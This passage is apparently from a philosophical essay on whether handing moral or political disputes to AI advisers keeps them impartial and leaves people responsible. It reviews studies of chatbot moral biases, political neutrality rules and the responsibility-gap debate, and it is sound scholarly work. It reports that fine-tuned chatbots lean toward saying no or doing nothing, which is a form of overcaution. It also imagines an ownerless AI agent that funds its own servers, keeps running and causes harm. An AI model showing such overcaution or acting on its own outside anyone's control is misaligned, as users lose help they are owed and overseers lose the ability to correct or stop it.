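Giubilini and Savulescu propose an "artificial moral advisor", software that comes closer to Firth's observer than a person can. The user enters her moral criteria, meaning the values, goals and principles she wants to act on. She might state them or answer questions from which the software works out rules. She might also choose a ready-made version, such as a Catholic one that a Catholic expert helped program or a utilitarian one from a utilitarian philosopher. The software then gathers the facts relevant to those criteria, compares the options and returns the one that fits best, perhaps with a ranking of the rest.

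Their examples are modest. Someone who cares about the environment wants to know which bin her cup should go in, and someone who cares about animals wants a restaurant that avoids intensively farmed meat. Both have already settled the moral question and lack only the time or information to act on their answer. An adviser could be very useful in such cases without displacing anyone's judgement.

The adviser would be dispassionate, and disinterested unless its user told it to favour someone. It would also be consistent, always giving the same advice for the same criteria and facts. But unlike Firth's observer, it would leave its user to decide what is morally relevant. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that its advice would therefore always have the form "if *these* are your principles", then you ought to do this.

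The adviser cannot settle a dispute between two users because its advice is conditional in this way. Suppose Maria uses the Catholic version and David the utilitarian one, and both ask how to vote in a referendum on legal abortion. Maria's adviser tells her that, given her principles, she should vote against. David's tells him that, given his, he should probably vote in favour. The two pieces of advice are compatible and can both be correct, but Maria and David still disagree.

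The proposal would let couples share the software, so that it takes account of a vegetarian partner when booking dinner. One restaurant can suit both people, but a law cannot both permit and forbid the same abortion, so someone would have to weigh Maria's criteria against David's. Giubilini and Savulescu would also have moral experts install basic filters, for example to stop the adviser from recommending killing. But Maria and David disagree about whether abortion is the kind of killing that such a filter should block, and the experts would have to decide that before either of them asked a question.

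*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes a similar limit in MedEthEx, an early working program that learned medical ethics from a professional ethicist. For each case, she rated how strongly four duties were at stake (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice) and said which response was right. The program then searched for a rule that explained all her judgements. It needed one definite answer for each case, so it could not learn from two trainers who disagreed. Its answers were estimates of what one particular ethicist would say.

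Giubilini and Savulescu think ethical relativism is indefensible, but they do not claim that their adviser would end disputes. They regard an adviser tuned to its user as a first step. If its advice seemed wrong to her, she might revise her principles or try another moral outlook, and in time people might come closer to agreement. Recent writers have moved further from the idea of a machine that judges. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that some scholars think these systems should prompt people to question their own assumptions instead of acting as moral arbiters.

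### Biases that nobody chose

Most people who ask a machine for moral advice today use a general chatbot. Its developer trained a large language model on vast amounts of text, then adjusted it through fine-tuning to behave in ways the developer and users like. The user usually doesn't state any moral principles, so any values that shape the answer come from the training or from the wording of the question.

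*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with people in four studies. The first gave 22 realistic dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices or whether to allow assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the common good. The models were more altruistic than the people but also showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting.

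In the second study, with 474 people, most of the models leaned towards answering "no", which the human answers did not show, so rewording a question could reverse the models' advice. The third study found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people's answers to the two wordings differed by 4.6 percentage points on average, while the gap for the models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7. The article also reports that the models made the altruistic choice 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before, but only about half the time when it required action. People chose it about half the time either way.

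A model with no stake in the abortion dispute could still fail a parliament badly if its answer depended on how the question was worded. It might answer no to both "Should we legalise abortion?" and "Should we keep the ban?", in which case whoever drafted the question would have decided the result.

Cheung and colleagues traced the likely cause in their fourth study by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The version the developer had fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases. The version without fine-tuning did not, and neither did one that researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. This complicates the critics' second premise. People chose how to train the chatbot, but presumably nobody at the company decided that it should advise against action. A verdict can depend on human choices even when nobody chose the value behind it, and then nobody is in a position to defend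 that value.

Newer models have replaced all four and may not share these tendencies. Tests of this kind are also fragile. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views do not hold up. This is a reason to doubt any single measurement of a model's values, but hardly a reason to trust the model as a judge.

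Xu, Zhu and Yan tested whether models give people equal weight. They ran nine models through 50,400 trials of ethical dilemmas in which the people involved differed in protected attributes, the kind of characteristic that discrimination law covers. Every model showed significant biases, but their preferences varied by model type and dilemma. For instance, the open-source models favoured marginalised groups more strongly.

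Models also differ in their general moral outlook. The Decoder reports on Philosophy Bench, in which Benedict Brady put leading models through 100 ethically difficult everyday scenarios. Claude refused tasks that would have required it to lie, while Grok did almost anything users asked. Three models, including a Claude model, scored the answers by majority vote, so the scoring was not independent of the developers under test. One developer's model can also change over time. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. Two people who agree to accept a machine's verdict would therefore also have to agree on which model and version to use.

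### Advice that people rate highly

Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) had 900 people rate the advice that GPT-4o and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column *The Ethicist*, gave on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder, the raters found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and saw no significant difference in nuance. When the work was still a preprint, Scientific American quoted its claim that such models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning", and reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus advised treating such studies with skepticism.

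Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, checked whether better-informed judges would agree. They compared Appiah's replies to 20 dilemmas with GPT-4's, and showed the model one of his columns so that style would matter less. Members of the public, MBA students and a panel of academics and clergy found the two sets of replies about equally useful. When they had to choose without knowing the source, they preferred the model's advice 57% of the time. The panel chose it 55.5% of the time, but was too small for that figure to mean much.

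In a further experiment with 642 people, 72.6% preferred a human adviser before seeing any advice. Among those who read both replies, 53.2% preferred Appiah's when the sources were named and 46.3% when they were hidden. Much of the initial resistance was therefore to the idea of a machine adviser rather than to its advice.

None of this measures impartiality, or even whether the advice was correct. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to an earlier experiment, argues that people rate models' moral answers highly because of their style. Meincke and colleagues reduced that problem by matching the style, but a rater may still prefer advice because she already agrees with it. People who write to *The Ethicist* are also asking what they themselves should do. The ratings therefore support using a model as an adviser more than as an arbiter between opponents.

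### Asking Grok who is right

People on the social network X sometimes use a machine as an arbiter. Anyone can tag Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, in a public thread, and it replies there. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 such exchanges between March and May 2025 and used another language model to sort them by purpose.

About four in five requests to Grok came as replies within an existing thread. Requests for information made up 36.6%, and requests to verify a claim another 17.8%. Bobek and colleagues classed a further 12.5% as debate, in which users asked questions like "Who is right?" or looked for arguments to support their view. This category also includes disputes about sport, such as whether Messi or Ronaldo is the better footballer. Politics came up in 38% of exchanges. But 76.8% of users called on Grok only once, so most had not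 made a habit of taking their disputes to it, and its replies usually reached few people.

The wording of the requests suggests that people mostly want a ruling on facts. *Fact-check?* (2026) notes, in its instructions for classifying threads in which users tagged Grok, that the query is almost always just "is this true?" A machine could answer that kind of question impartially in every sense, if it were accurate. But Bobek and colleagues cite a study in which Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers only about 54% of the time.

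Corrections made by calling on Grok do seem to provoke fewer personal attacks. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, looked at 100 replies that corrected false claims, some written by users and the rest made by calling on Grok. Personal attacks followed within a day in 72% of the human corrections and in none of Grok's. The sample is small, and people who call on Grok may differ from those who argue for themselves. Still, people may plausibly take a correction less personally when no opponent seems to have won. That would be a benefit of disinterest, or at least of its appearance, even if the correction was wrong.

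### Rival rules for neutrality

Neutrality is harder to achieve on political questions. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reviews work from 2025 which found that models' writing on debated issues aligns more closely with US Democrats than with Republicans, and that more of the political material in their training data leans left than right. Everyone in this debate says they want models to be neutral, but they mean different things by it.

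*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, a White House executive order issued in July 2025, requires that language models bought by federal agencies be truthful and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma the models must not favour. Neutrality in the order mainly means that developers have not deliberately added an ideology.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, took a different approach in its 2025 editions. By default, the model should describe the significant views fairly, with particular attention to those that reliable evidence supports, and avoid taking a stance on moral questions. It should, however, call clear-cut violations of fundamental human rights wrong. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in the version of January 2026, says Claude should be reticent, much like a judge or civil servant. Claude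 should not volunteer opinions where informed people disagree because their values differ, such as on the ethics of abortion, but it should speak plainly where the evidence is clear.

These rules overlap and would probably produce similar answers in most cases. They differ over where neutrality should stop. Many opponents of abortion consider it a clear-cut violation of the right to life, and many supporters consider a ban a clear-cut violation of women's rights. A developer who treats the question as contested has therefore rejected both views. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) quotes principles from Anthropic's earlier research that raise the same difficulty. They asked a model to reconsider answers that were, among other things, "racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". Whether a person sees that rule as ordinary decency or as ideology depends partly on what they consider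 sexist.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the problem by letting people on the two sides of an issue judge the answers. Each answer gets two scores, one for each side's approval. They discard an answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. They then choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap between its two scores.

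Suppose two sides score three answers. The first answer gets 0.80 from one side and 0.40 from the other, the second gets 0.65 and 0.62, and the third gets 0.50 from both. The third has equal scores, but it drops out because both sides prefer the second. The second then beats the first because the gap between its scores is 0.03 instead of 0.40.

To test the definition, the researchers asked 7,434 Americans about 20 disputed issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. Each participant stated a position on four issues and rated an AI answer on each, without knowing which model had produced it. On average, the default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama won more approval from liberals, while Grok's did not. The lean varied by issue. Approval was most even between the two sides for answers written to be balanced, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence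 about reasonable disagreement. Average approval of these answers differed by less than 5% between the sides, and was less than 10% lower than approval of answers that took the participant's own side.

This is good evidence that a machine can discuss a bitter dispute in a way that both sides accept. But a balanced answer doesn't settle the dispute. On abortion, it would give the parliament a fair summary, and the parliament would still have to decide the law. Stray and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition depends on choices. They aim for equal approval from the two sides, but note that someone might prefer approval in proportion to each side's size. Other researchers ask raters whether an answer favours one party. A refusal to discuss abortion might annoy everyone and still pass that test, because it favours nobody.

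### Whether a known bias is better than a politician's

Defenders of the machine can concede nearly all of this and still have a strong reply. Politicians and judges are not neutral either, and nobody can put the same dilemma to a minister thousands of times with the wording changed. Researchers can do that with a model, and they may find the cause of a bias, as Cheung and colleagues did when they compared versions of Llama. A developer can then retrain the model and test it again. On this view, a bias that people can measure and correct is better than one that a politician hides or does not know about.

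The reply is most convincing where everyone agrees the bias is a mistake. For example, no side in any dispute thinks a model should answer "no" to both a question and its opposite. Removing that bias doesn't require taking a position on abortion or any other issue, and it would make the model more reliable.

Omission bias is a harder case because many people, including many moral philosophers, believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. If a developer trained a model to treat the two alike, a utilitarian would say this removed a bias, while someone who believes in the distinction would say it added one. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* makes the related point that anyone who corrects a model's cognitive biases has to decide which, if any, it should keep. Similarly, a developer can move a model to the political left or right, but someone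 has to decide where the middle is.

Correcting a bias also requires that people outside the company can find it. Stray and colleagues complain that developers' own tests of neutrality are proprietary, with opaque methods and no rigorous definitions of terms like "balance" and "bias". One model may also advise millions of people, so a bias too slight to notice in a single conversation could matter more than one politician's prejudice. Voters can remove a politician, and the politician's rivals have prejudices of their own. The defenders' comparison therefore works best for a model that has competitors and that independent researchers can test freely.

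Abiri argues that a private company lacks the political legitimacy to choose an AI model's values for everyone, however openly it publishes its principles. He proposes that the public help draft a constitution, through hearings and citizens' assemblies, that developers would have to use in training every leading model in the country. This might make the choice of values more legitimate, but it would not make it neutral. Citizens who lost the argument over abortion in the assembly would get answers from a model trained on the winners' principles, much as they already live under laws they voted against.

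## Whether deferring to a machine removes responsibility

The critics' third premise is that people who hand a dispute to a machine stay responsible for the outcome, but others can no longer make them answer for it. The first part is a claim in moral philosophy. Wiener asserted it without arguing for it when he warned that responsibility cast to the winds comes back, and some philosophers think that certain machines leave nobody responsible.

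### One death on a waiting list

A hospital can perform ten heart operations a week and has sixty people waiting. Its surgeons want to treat the sickest first, while its managers want to prioritize those who would gain the most years of life. Tired of the quarrel, the director buys a program that ranks patients by expected years gained, and she tells her staff to follow its list. One patient, Mr Reyes, would have been twelfth on the surgeons' list. The program ranks him fifty-first, and he dies in his fourth week of waiting.

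Whether the director is responsible for his death depends on which of four meanings of "responsible" we use. She helped to cause it, since under the surgeons' list he would have had his operation in the second week. But his heart disease and the program's ranking also caused it. Causing an outcome depends only on what would have happened otherwise, so even an inanimate object, such as a burst pipe, can be a cause.

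Because she runs the hospital, she also had a duty, before anyone died, to make sure that it treated the patients on the list in a defensible order. She can give the work to a deputy, who then has a duty of his own, but she must still choose a competent deputy and check on him. She can't give the duty to the program, because software can't owe Mr Reyes anything.

Having to answer for an outcome means owing an explanation to the people it affects. If Mr Reyes's widow asks why her husband came fifty-first, the director is the person who ought to tell her. The director owes this explanation even if there is no accountability, meaning no law or procedure that would force her to give it.

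Whether she is to blame depends on further facts, such as what she knew, what she could have found out and what else she could have done. The widow may have no good ground for blaming her if she tested the program carefully and it saves more lives than the surgeons' list did, but probably does if she bought it without reading the test results. An excuse can therefore remove the blame without removing the duty or the obligation to explain. Much confusion about machines comes from assuming that someone who is not to blame has nothing to answer for.

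The director might say that the program is responsible. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, applies three conditions from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. An agent is morally responsible only if it faces a choice between better and worse options, can judge them, and has the control needed to choose between them. The director meets all three conditions, but a ranking program arguably meets none, since it computes a score and has no view about whether the score is fair. Dai grants that a language model might be able to represent moral judgements, but doubts that it has the relevant control. That doubt is weaker for a system that books the operations itself than for one that only prints a list.

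But even a program that met all three conditions would not relieve the director of responsibility, because one party can become responsible without making another less so. A killer's guilt, for example, does not reduce the guilt of the man who hired him.

### Choosing one's adviser

The best-known argument that responsibility returns to the person who tries to hand it over comes from Jean-Paul Sartre. *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946) describes a student who could either leave for England to join the Free French or stay with his mother, who lived only for him. He wanted to avenge his elder brother, whom the Germans had killed in 1940. General principles didn't help him decide. The Christian command to love his neighbour, for example, didn't settle whether that meant his mother or his countrymen. He asked Sartre for advice, and Sartre told him that he was free and had to choose.

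Sartre thought that the student had already gone some way towards choosing. He could have asked a priest instead, but some priests collaborated with the Germans, some resisted and some waited to see who would win. In Sartre's words, "to choose an adviser is nevertheless to commit oneself by that choice." The argument has three steps:

1. Someone who consults an adviser has picked that adviser over others.
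2. He already knows, more or less, what each of them would advise.
3. So in picking the adviser he has picked the advice, and he is as responsible for acting on it as if he had consulted nobody.

This describes the director well if a rival firm had offered her a program that ranks patients by urgency. She knew that ranking them by years of life gained would usually put the young ahead of the old. She settled the quarrel in the managers' favour when she signed the contract, so she cannot honestly tell the widow that the program settled it.

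The second step fails when nobody can foresee the verdict. The director knew the program's aim, but not where it would put any particular patient, or that it would count missed appointments against Mr Reyes. She didn't choose his place on the list, but she did choose to act on a list whose contents she couldn't predict, much as someone who tosses a coin chooses to leave the outcome to chance. She has to defend that choice, and whether she deserves blame depends on whether it was a reasonable risk to take with other people's lives.

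It also matters whether the machine is an adviser or an arbiter. The director sees an adviser's list before she acts on it, so she can still decide not to follow it, even if it surprises her. If she has bound the hospital in advance to accept whatever an arbiter produces, her only choice was to use the arbiter. Sartre's argument is therefore most convincing for advisers, where few people would deny its conclusion. It is weaker for an arbiter whose verdicts nobody can foresee, which is often what people who appeal to the machine hope for.

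If the health ministry imposes the program on every hospital, the first step fails as well, because the director did not choose the program. Sartre's reply to this kind of case is that Abraham, commanded by an angel to sacrifice his son, still had to decide whether it really was an angel. An officer who orders an attack is also following orders, but they are general, and the lives of ten, fourteen or twenty men depend on how he interprets them. The reply works less well for a ranked list of names, which leaves almost nothing to interpret. The director can still comply, protest or warn the ministry about a fault she has noticed, and she is responsible for which she does. But the ministry is responsible for the choice to rank patients by years gained.

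Refusing may also have serious consequences. Sartre holds that someone who declines to choose has still made a choice, and that people are always "without excuse". The first claim seems right. A director who would lose her post for ignoring the list is still choosing when she follows it. The second is too strong. If the ministry threatened to close the hospital unless she complied, most people would rightly blame her much less. Sartre's argument shows that deferring is something a person does, but not that she deserves the same blame whatever would happen if she refused.

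### Kant on books, pastors and doctors

Immanuel Kant worried in his 1784 essay "An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?" that people who let others judge for them may lose the ability to judge at all. He called this condition immaturity, the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. He wrote, "I need not think, so long as I can pay," and gave the examples of relying on a book for understanding, a spiritual adviser for conscience and a doctor for decisions about diet.

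Kant held that people bring immaturity on themselves when they have the understanding to think for themselves but lack the courage. Suppose the director has used the program for ten years and now says that nobody in the hospital could rank the patients without it. This may be true, and it may excuse her for following the list this week, but she is responsible for letting the skill lapse. Kant called dogmas and formulas "mechanical instruments" and compared them to a ball and chain. He wrote that someone who threw them off would still hesitate to jump the narrowest trench, for lack of practice.

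Kant accepted that people must sometimes follow rules they disagree with. An officer on duty must obey orders, a citizen must pay his taxes and a clergyman must teach his church's doctrine. In those roles they act as parts of a machine, but each may also publish criticisms as a scholar addressing the reading public. By the same reasoning, the director could follow the ministry's list at work and criticize it in print. But Kant also held that a clergyman who found something in the doctrine that contradicted the essence of religion would have to resign.

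He was strictest about arrangements that nobody may revisit. He argued that a synod cannot bind its members permanently to a fixed set of doctrines. Such a contract is void even if the highest power in the state ratifies it, because one age may not stop the next from correcting its mistakes. A people might accept such an order for a short time while it looked for a better one. By this standard, a hospital could adopt the program for a year and then review it in public, but the ministry could not impose it permanently and forbid criticism.

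The doctor is the weakest of Kant's three examples. Most people who ask a doctor about their diet do so because the doctor knows more, and that is not cowardly. If a machine knew more than the director about which patients ought to come first, calling her lazy for deferring to it would not be enough to show that she should ignore it.

### The dispute over moral deference

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions. He is happy to depend on Google Maps to get around New York, but thinks something is wrong with depending on the moral app, even assuming that moral questions have true answers and that some people know them.

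Howell distinguishes three ways the director might defer to the program. In empirical deference, she accepts the program's estimate of each patient's chance of surviving the operation. In derivative deference, she has her own values, such as giving some priority to the very sick, and the program works out what they imply for sixty patients. He compares this to a believer who asks a priest to act as a "moral calculator" because honesty and honouring his parents conflict. In foundational deference, she adopts a value from the program that she did not hold before, for example that parents of young children should come first.

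Howell finds empirical deference unproblematic and foundational deference the most troubling. Derivative deference falls in between, and is more troubling when the person doesn't know which of her values the adviser is using. He thinks the fault lies in the person who needs to defer rather than in the act, because deferring is sometimes plainly right.

Alison Hills makes the best-known case against moral deference in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She argues that ordinary adults have strong reasons not to settle moral questions on someone else's word, even an expert's, because deference may pass on a true belief but does not pass on understanding. She allows that there are probably exceptions.

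Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, treats this understanding as a set of six abilities. Someone who understands why an act is right can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She can draw the verdict from the reasons and give the reasons for the verdict, and she can do both in similar cases. The director gets none of these abilities from her list. She can see that Mrs Lind comes before Mr Reyes, but not whether Mrs Lind would still come first if she were ten years older.

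Hills values moral understanding partly because she thinks an act has moral worth only if the person acts on the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right does the right thing, but his act has no moral worth. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes her contrast between a virtuous person, who is her own moral compass, and someone who merely has access to one. A director who follows a flawless list would be the second kind of person.

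Hills accepts that some people should defer anyway, including children and perhaps adults whose judgement is badly biased. She cites the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at recognising it, and so should take women's word when they call a man sexist. A defender of the program could argue that surgeons should likewise defer to it if they keep moving patients up the list because the patients' families complain loudly.

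David Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, goes further and argues that deference is sometimes a duty. People ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong, at least when other things are equal, and following an expert who is more likely to be right may be the way to do this. Suppose that the director would wrong eight patients in every hundred if she ranked them herself, and three if she followed the program. If she insisted on her own judgement, she would wrong five more patients in every hundred so that she could act with understanding.

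Enoch takes people's unease seriously. *Moral Deference*, an online version of the paper, traces it to the emotions that usually go with moral judgement, which are about particular people and acts. A good doctor cares about Mr Reyes's fear and breathlessness, not just about doing whatever turns out to be right. Enoch adds that people feel similar unease about any opaque evidence in moral matters.

 

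In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen agrees with Enoch that refusing to defer can be reckless, but holds that continuing to defer is worse than deferring once. His example is someone who learns from a friend that hunting arctic foxes to extinction is wrong. If she still believes it twenty years later only because her friend told her, she has let herself down. Nobody would think so if she still took the friend's word for the foxes' mating habits. Knutzen concludes that there is a presumption against moral deference, which urgency can override. The director could follow the list this week, because her patients cannot wait, but over the following year she should find out why it ranks them as it does. He also allows that people may need the time for other important goals, which is a large exception for someone who runs a hospital.

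Enoch's argument applies to a machine only if people have good reason to think that it is more often right about the moral question than they are. Howell suggests that they might get such a reason by testing an adviser on matters they judge well themselves, and they could then trust it on others. In Practical Ethics' *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?*, the writer does this with people. He takes many of his moral views from advisers who share his general outlook, and he occasionally checks their reasoning with "spot tests". He adds that he would still be responsible for a decision if he ignored it or took the default course.

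He is more cautious about machines, because spot tests get harder as the reasoning gets more complicated, and because a machine's rare errors may be extreme. He mentions two pricing programs that bid against each other until a book about flies cost $23 million. If a human adviser is wrong one time in ten and a machine one time in ten thousand, the machine's errors must be more than a thousand times as bad on average before it does more harm. That seems unlikely for one patient in one hospital, but it is easier to imagine if a single program ranks a whole country's patients and the same error affects all of them.

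Neither side in this dispute thinks that deference removes responsibility. Enoch's argument requires the director to remain responsible, because a duty to reduce her own wrongdoing would give her a reason to follow the better list only if what she did on its advice counted as her own act. Hills withholds moral credit from a person who does the right thing on someone else's word, but the act is still that person's own. Hills's view seems to leave the director in an unattractive position, where she can be blamed for carelessly following a bad list but can't get credit for following a good one.

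### The responsibility gap

All of this assumes that the director could have found out what she was relying on. Machines that keep learning make that less certain. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that they leave some harms for which nobody can fairly take the blame. With a step that he may have thought too obvious to need much defence, the argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control its behaviour.
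2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, in principle, predict its future behaviour.
3. So it is not fair to hold them responsible for it.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot be held responsible for behaviour they cannot predict, and that traditional ways of assigning responsibility cannot bridge the resulting gap. He thought society could avoid the gap only by giving up such machines, which he considered unrealistic.

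Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007) and gave the fourth step more attention. If such a weapon commits a war crime, it would be unfair to blame programmers who had warned the army of the risk, or the commanding officer, who could not control which targets the weapon selected. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use these weapons, since someone must be responsible for the deaths in a war.

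The gap might open in the hospital if the program learns from each month's records and, in its seventh month, starts to rank people lower for missed appointments, because patients who miss them have tended to recover less well. Mr Reyes had missed three while caring for his wife. Nobody at the hospital or the software company chose this rule or knew about it, just as presumably nobody chose the preference for inaction that Cheung and colleagues found in chatbots.

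The first premise is doubtful. A man who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but people rightly blame him because he could predict that it might bite someone. Similarly, the director could not have predicted the rule about appointments, but she could have predicted that a program which keeps changing might get worse, and that is a reason to check it every month. If she skipped the checks, she was negligent, and the program's unpredictability counts against her instead of excusing her.

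This reply does not close the gap entirely. Sometimes harm will happen even though everyone took reasonable care, but such cases are not new. A patient may die from a side effect that no trial of the drug could have revealed, and people usually call this a tragedy without supposing that someone ought to be responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* treats Matthias's claim as a matter of degree, with people becoming less responsible as they lose control over a technology. That is more plausible than the all-or-nothing version, but it only supports reducing the director's share of the blame, not eliminating it.

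Deferring to a machine may remove more than blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps. A culpability gap, the kind Matthias had in mind, leaves nobody to blame. A moral accountability gap leaves people unable to explain what they did with the machine's help, and a public accountability gap leaves citizens unable to get an explanation from officials. In an active responsibility gap, the people who build and use the machine don't recognise their duties or cannot carry them out. Someone could close the first gap and leave the others open. For example, if the director took all the blame and resigned, the widow might still not learn why her husband ranked fifty-first.

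In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that such a gap exists. He argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that people can extend to new technologies. In the hospital case, they might demand an explanation from the company, retrain the program and require the director to report on it. These responses are useful and would probably prevent further deaths. But retraining a program is a poor substitute for blame if the widow wants someone to feel remorse, and a critic could say that Tigard describes how to cope with the gap without showing that it doesn't exist.

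Peter Königs asks why anyone should mind. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argues that those who worry about gaps have not made clear when they occur, and that the main reasons for fearing them are weaker than they look. One of those reasons is that gaps would have bad consequences. If nobody could be to blame, the hospital and the company might grow careless. But in the cases that survive the objection about the dog, everyone has taken care, so no careless person escapes. The law can also make a company pay for harm without proving fault, which gives it a reason to be careful whether or not anyone deserves blame. (John Danaher goes further and argues that some gaps are worth accepting.)

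Often the difficulty is that too many people are responsible. The company released a program that keeps learning without a way to monitor it, the director put off the monthly review, and a clerk noticed the pattern and didn't mention it. Each of them is partly to blame for Mr Reyes's death, and each can point to the others. No single fault seems large enough to match what happened, so the widow may feel that nobody is responsible, even though all three are.

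The most convincing recent example of a gap in responsibility involves a machine that nobody directs. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. Its code may come from contributors all over the world, so people looking for someone responsible may find nobody.

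Leibo and colleagues suggest borrowing from maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and hear a case against it in its own name. Ships can cause great harm while their owners are far away or hidden behind shell companies, so the law made the ship itself a defendant that courts could always reach, without supposing that ships are conscious. If the owners do not appear, the court can sell the ship to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues think courts could similarly seize an AI agent's money or halt its software.

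This would compensate a victim and stop further harm, which is valuable. But it would not make the agent blameworthy, just as a ship can be sold without deserving it. It also suits ownerless agents much better than the hospital case, where the director and the company can both be found. If the law gave the ranking program its own status there, the director and the company might use it as a scapegoat.

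### Responsibility that nobody enforces

A death that nobody is responsible for and a death that nobody has to answer for may look the same to the widow. To tell them apart, someone has to find out who knew what. Psychologists have tested how people assign blame, but that is a separate question, because people may blame the wrong person or nobody.

An inquiry into Mr Reyes's death might find an email in which a nurse warned the director, five months earlier, that the program was giving lower priority to patients who looked after relatives. In that case, the director was responsible in all four senses from the start, although she faced no consequences before the inquiry. She helped to cause the death, neglected her duty, owes the widow an explanation and deserves blame.

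The inquiry might instead find that the company and the hospital ran sensible checks every month, and that no check available at the time would have revealed the rule about appointments. Then nobody deserves blame for the death, and the program has not relieved anyone of blame. A legislature could make the hospital compensate the widow, but it could not make the director guilty by passing a law. The director would still have to explain what happened and get the program corrected.

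The inquiry might also find that the hospital kept no record of how the list changed from month to month, so nobody can now say whether a careful check would have caught the fault. Even in this case, which people are especially likely to describe as a responsibility gap, someone at the hospital had a duty to keep those records or to insist that the company did. That person is to blame for the missing records even if nobody can establish who is to blame for the death.

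## Whether the appeal expresses a wish to escape judgement

The critics' fourth premise is that a machine attracts people partly because it lets them avoid answering for a decision. Wiener admitted that this motive is hard to establish in any particular case. Psychologists and economists have since run experiments on people who pass difficult choices to someone else, and some have recently replaced that other person with a machine. Their results give the premise fair support when people are responsible for a decision they would rather not make. They are much weaker evidence about citizens who would like a machine to replace their politicians.

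Suppose a council has twelve flats to let and ninety families on its waiting list. The housing committee, tired of angry letters, votes to let a program pick the families. Mrs Osei, who is on the list, also wants the program, because she believes that committee members favour their friends. She is not escaping a decision, because she had none to make. The fourth premise may therefore be true of the committee but false of her.

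### Where the charge comes from

The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm gave the broadest version in *Escape from Freedom* (1941). He argued that people in the modern West had gained freedom from the church, the guild and the village but lost the security those ties had given them. Many felt alone and powerless, and some tried to get rid of their freedom by submitting to a leader, by destroying what threatened them, or by thinking and wanting whatever everyone else did. Fromm mainly wanted to explain the appeal of Nazism, but he also described anonymous authorities, such as science and public opinion, which people obey without noticing that anyone is giving orders. A program that ranks families could easily become such an authority.

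Fromm's theory is hard to test because it would fit whether Mrs Osei supports the program or opposes it. She may be submitting to an authority if she supports it, or conforming if she opposes it because her neighbours do.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, applied a similar worry to computers in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. He distinguished deciding, which a machine can do by calculation, from choosing, which requires judgement, and he argued that people should never give some choices to a computer, however capable it becomes. He also thought that believing technology is inevitable eases people's consciences. On this account, the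 committee might buy the program only because every other council has one, and still be relieved that nobody seems to have chosen it.

The historian Theodore Porter found the same attraction in quantification, a much older technique. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995) he called it "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed increasingly strict rules for calculating the costs and benefits of water projects such as dams. Porter traced these rules to the Corps's need to defend its choices against rival agencies and powerful opponents. Officials needed numbers when others distrusted them too much to accept their judgement alone. If Porter is right, the two motives in the housing case are connected, and the committee wants cover because families like Mrs Osei's distrust it.

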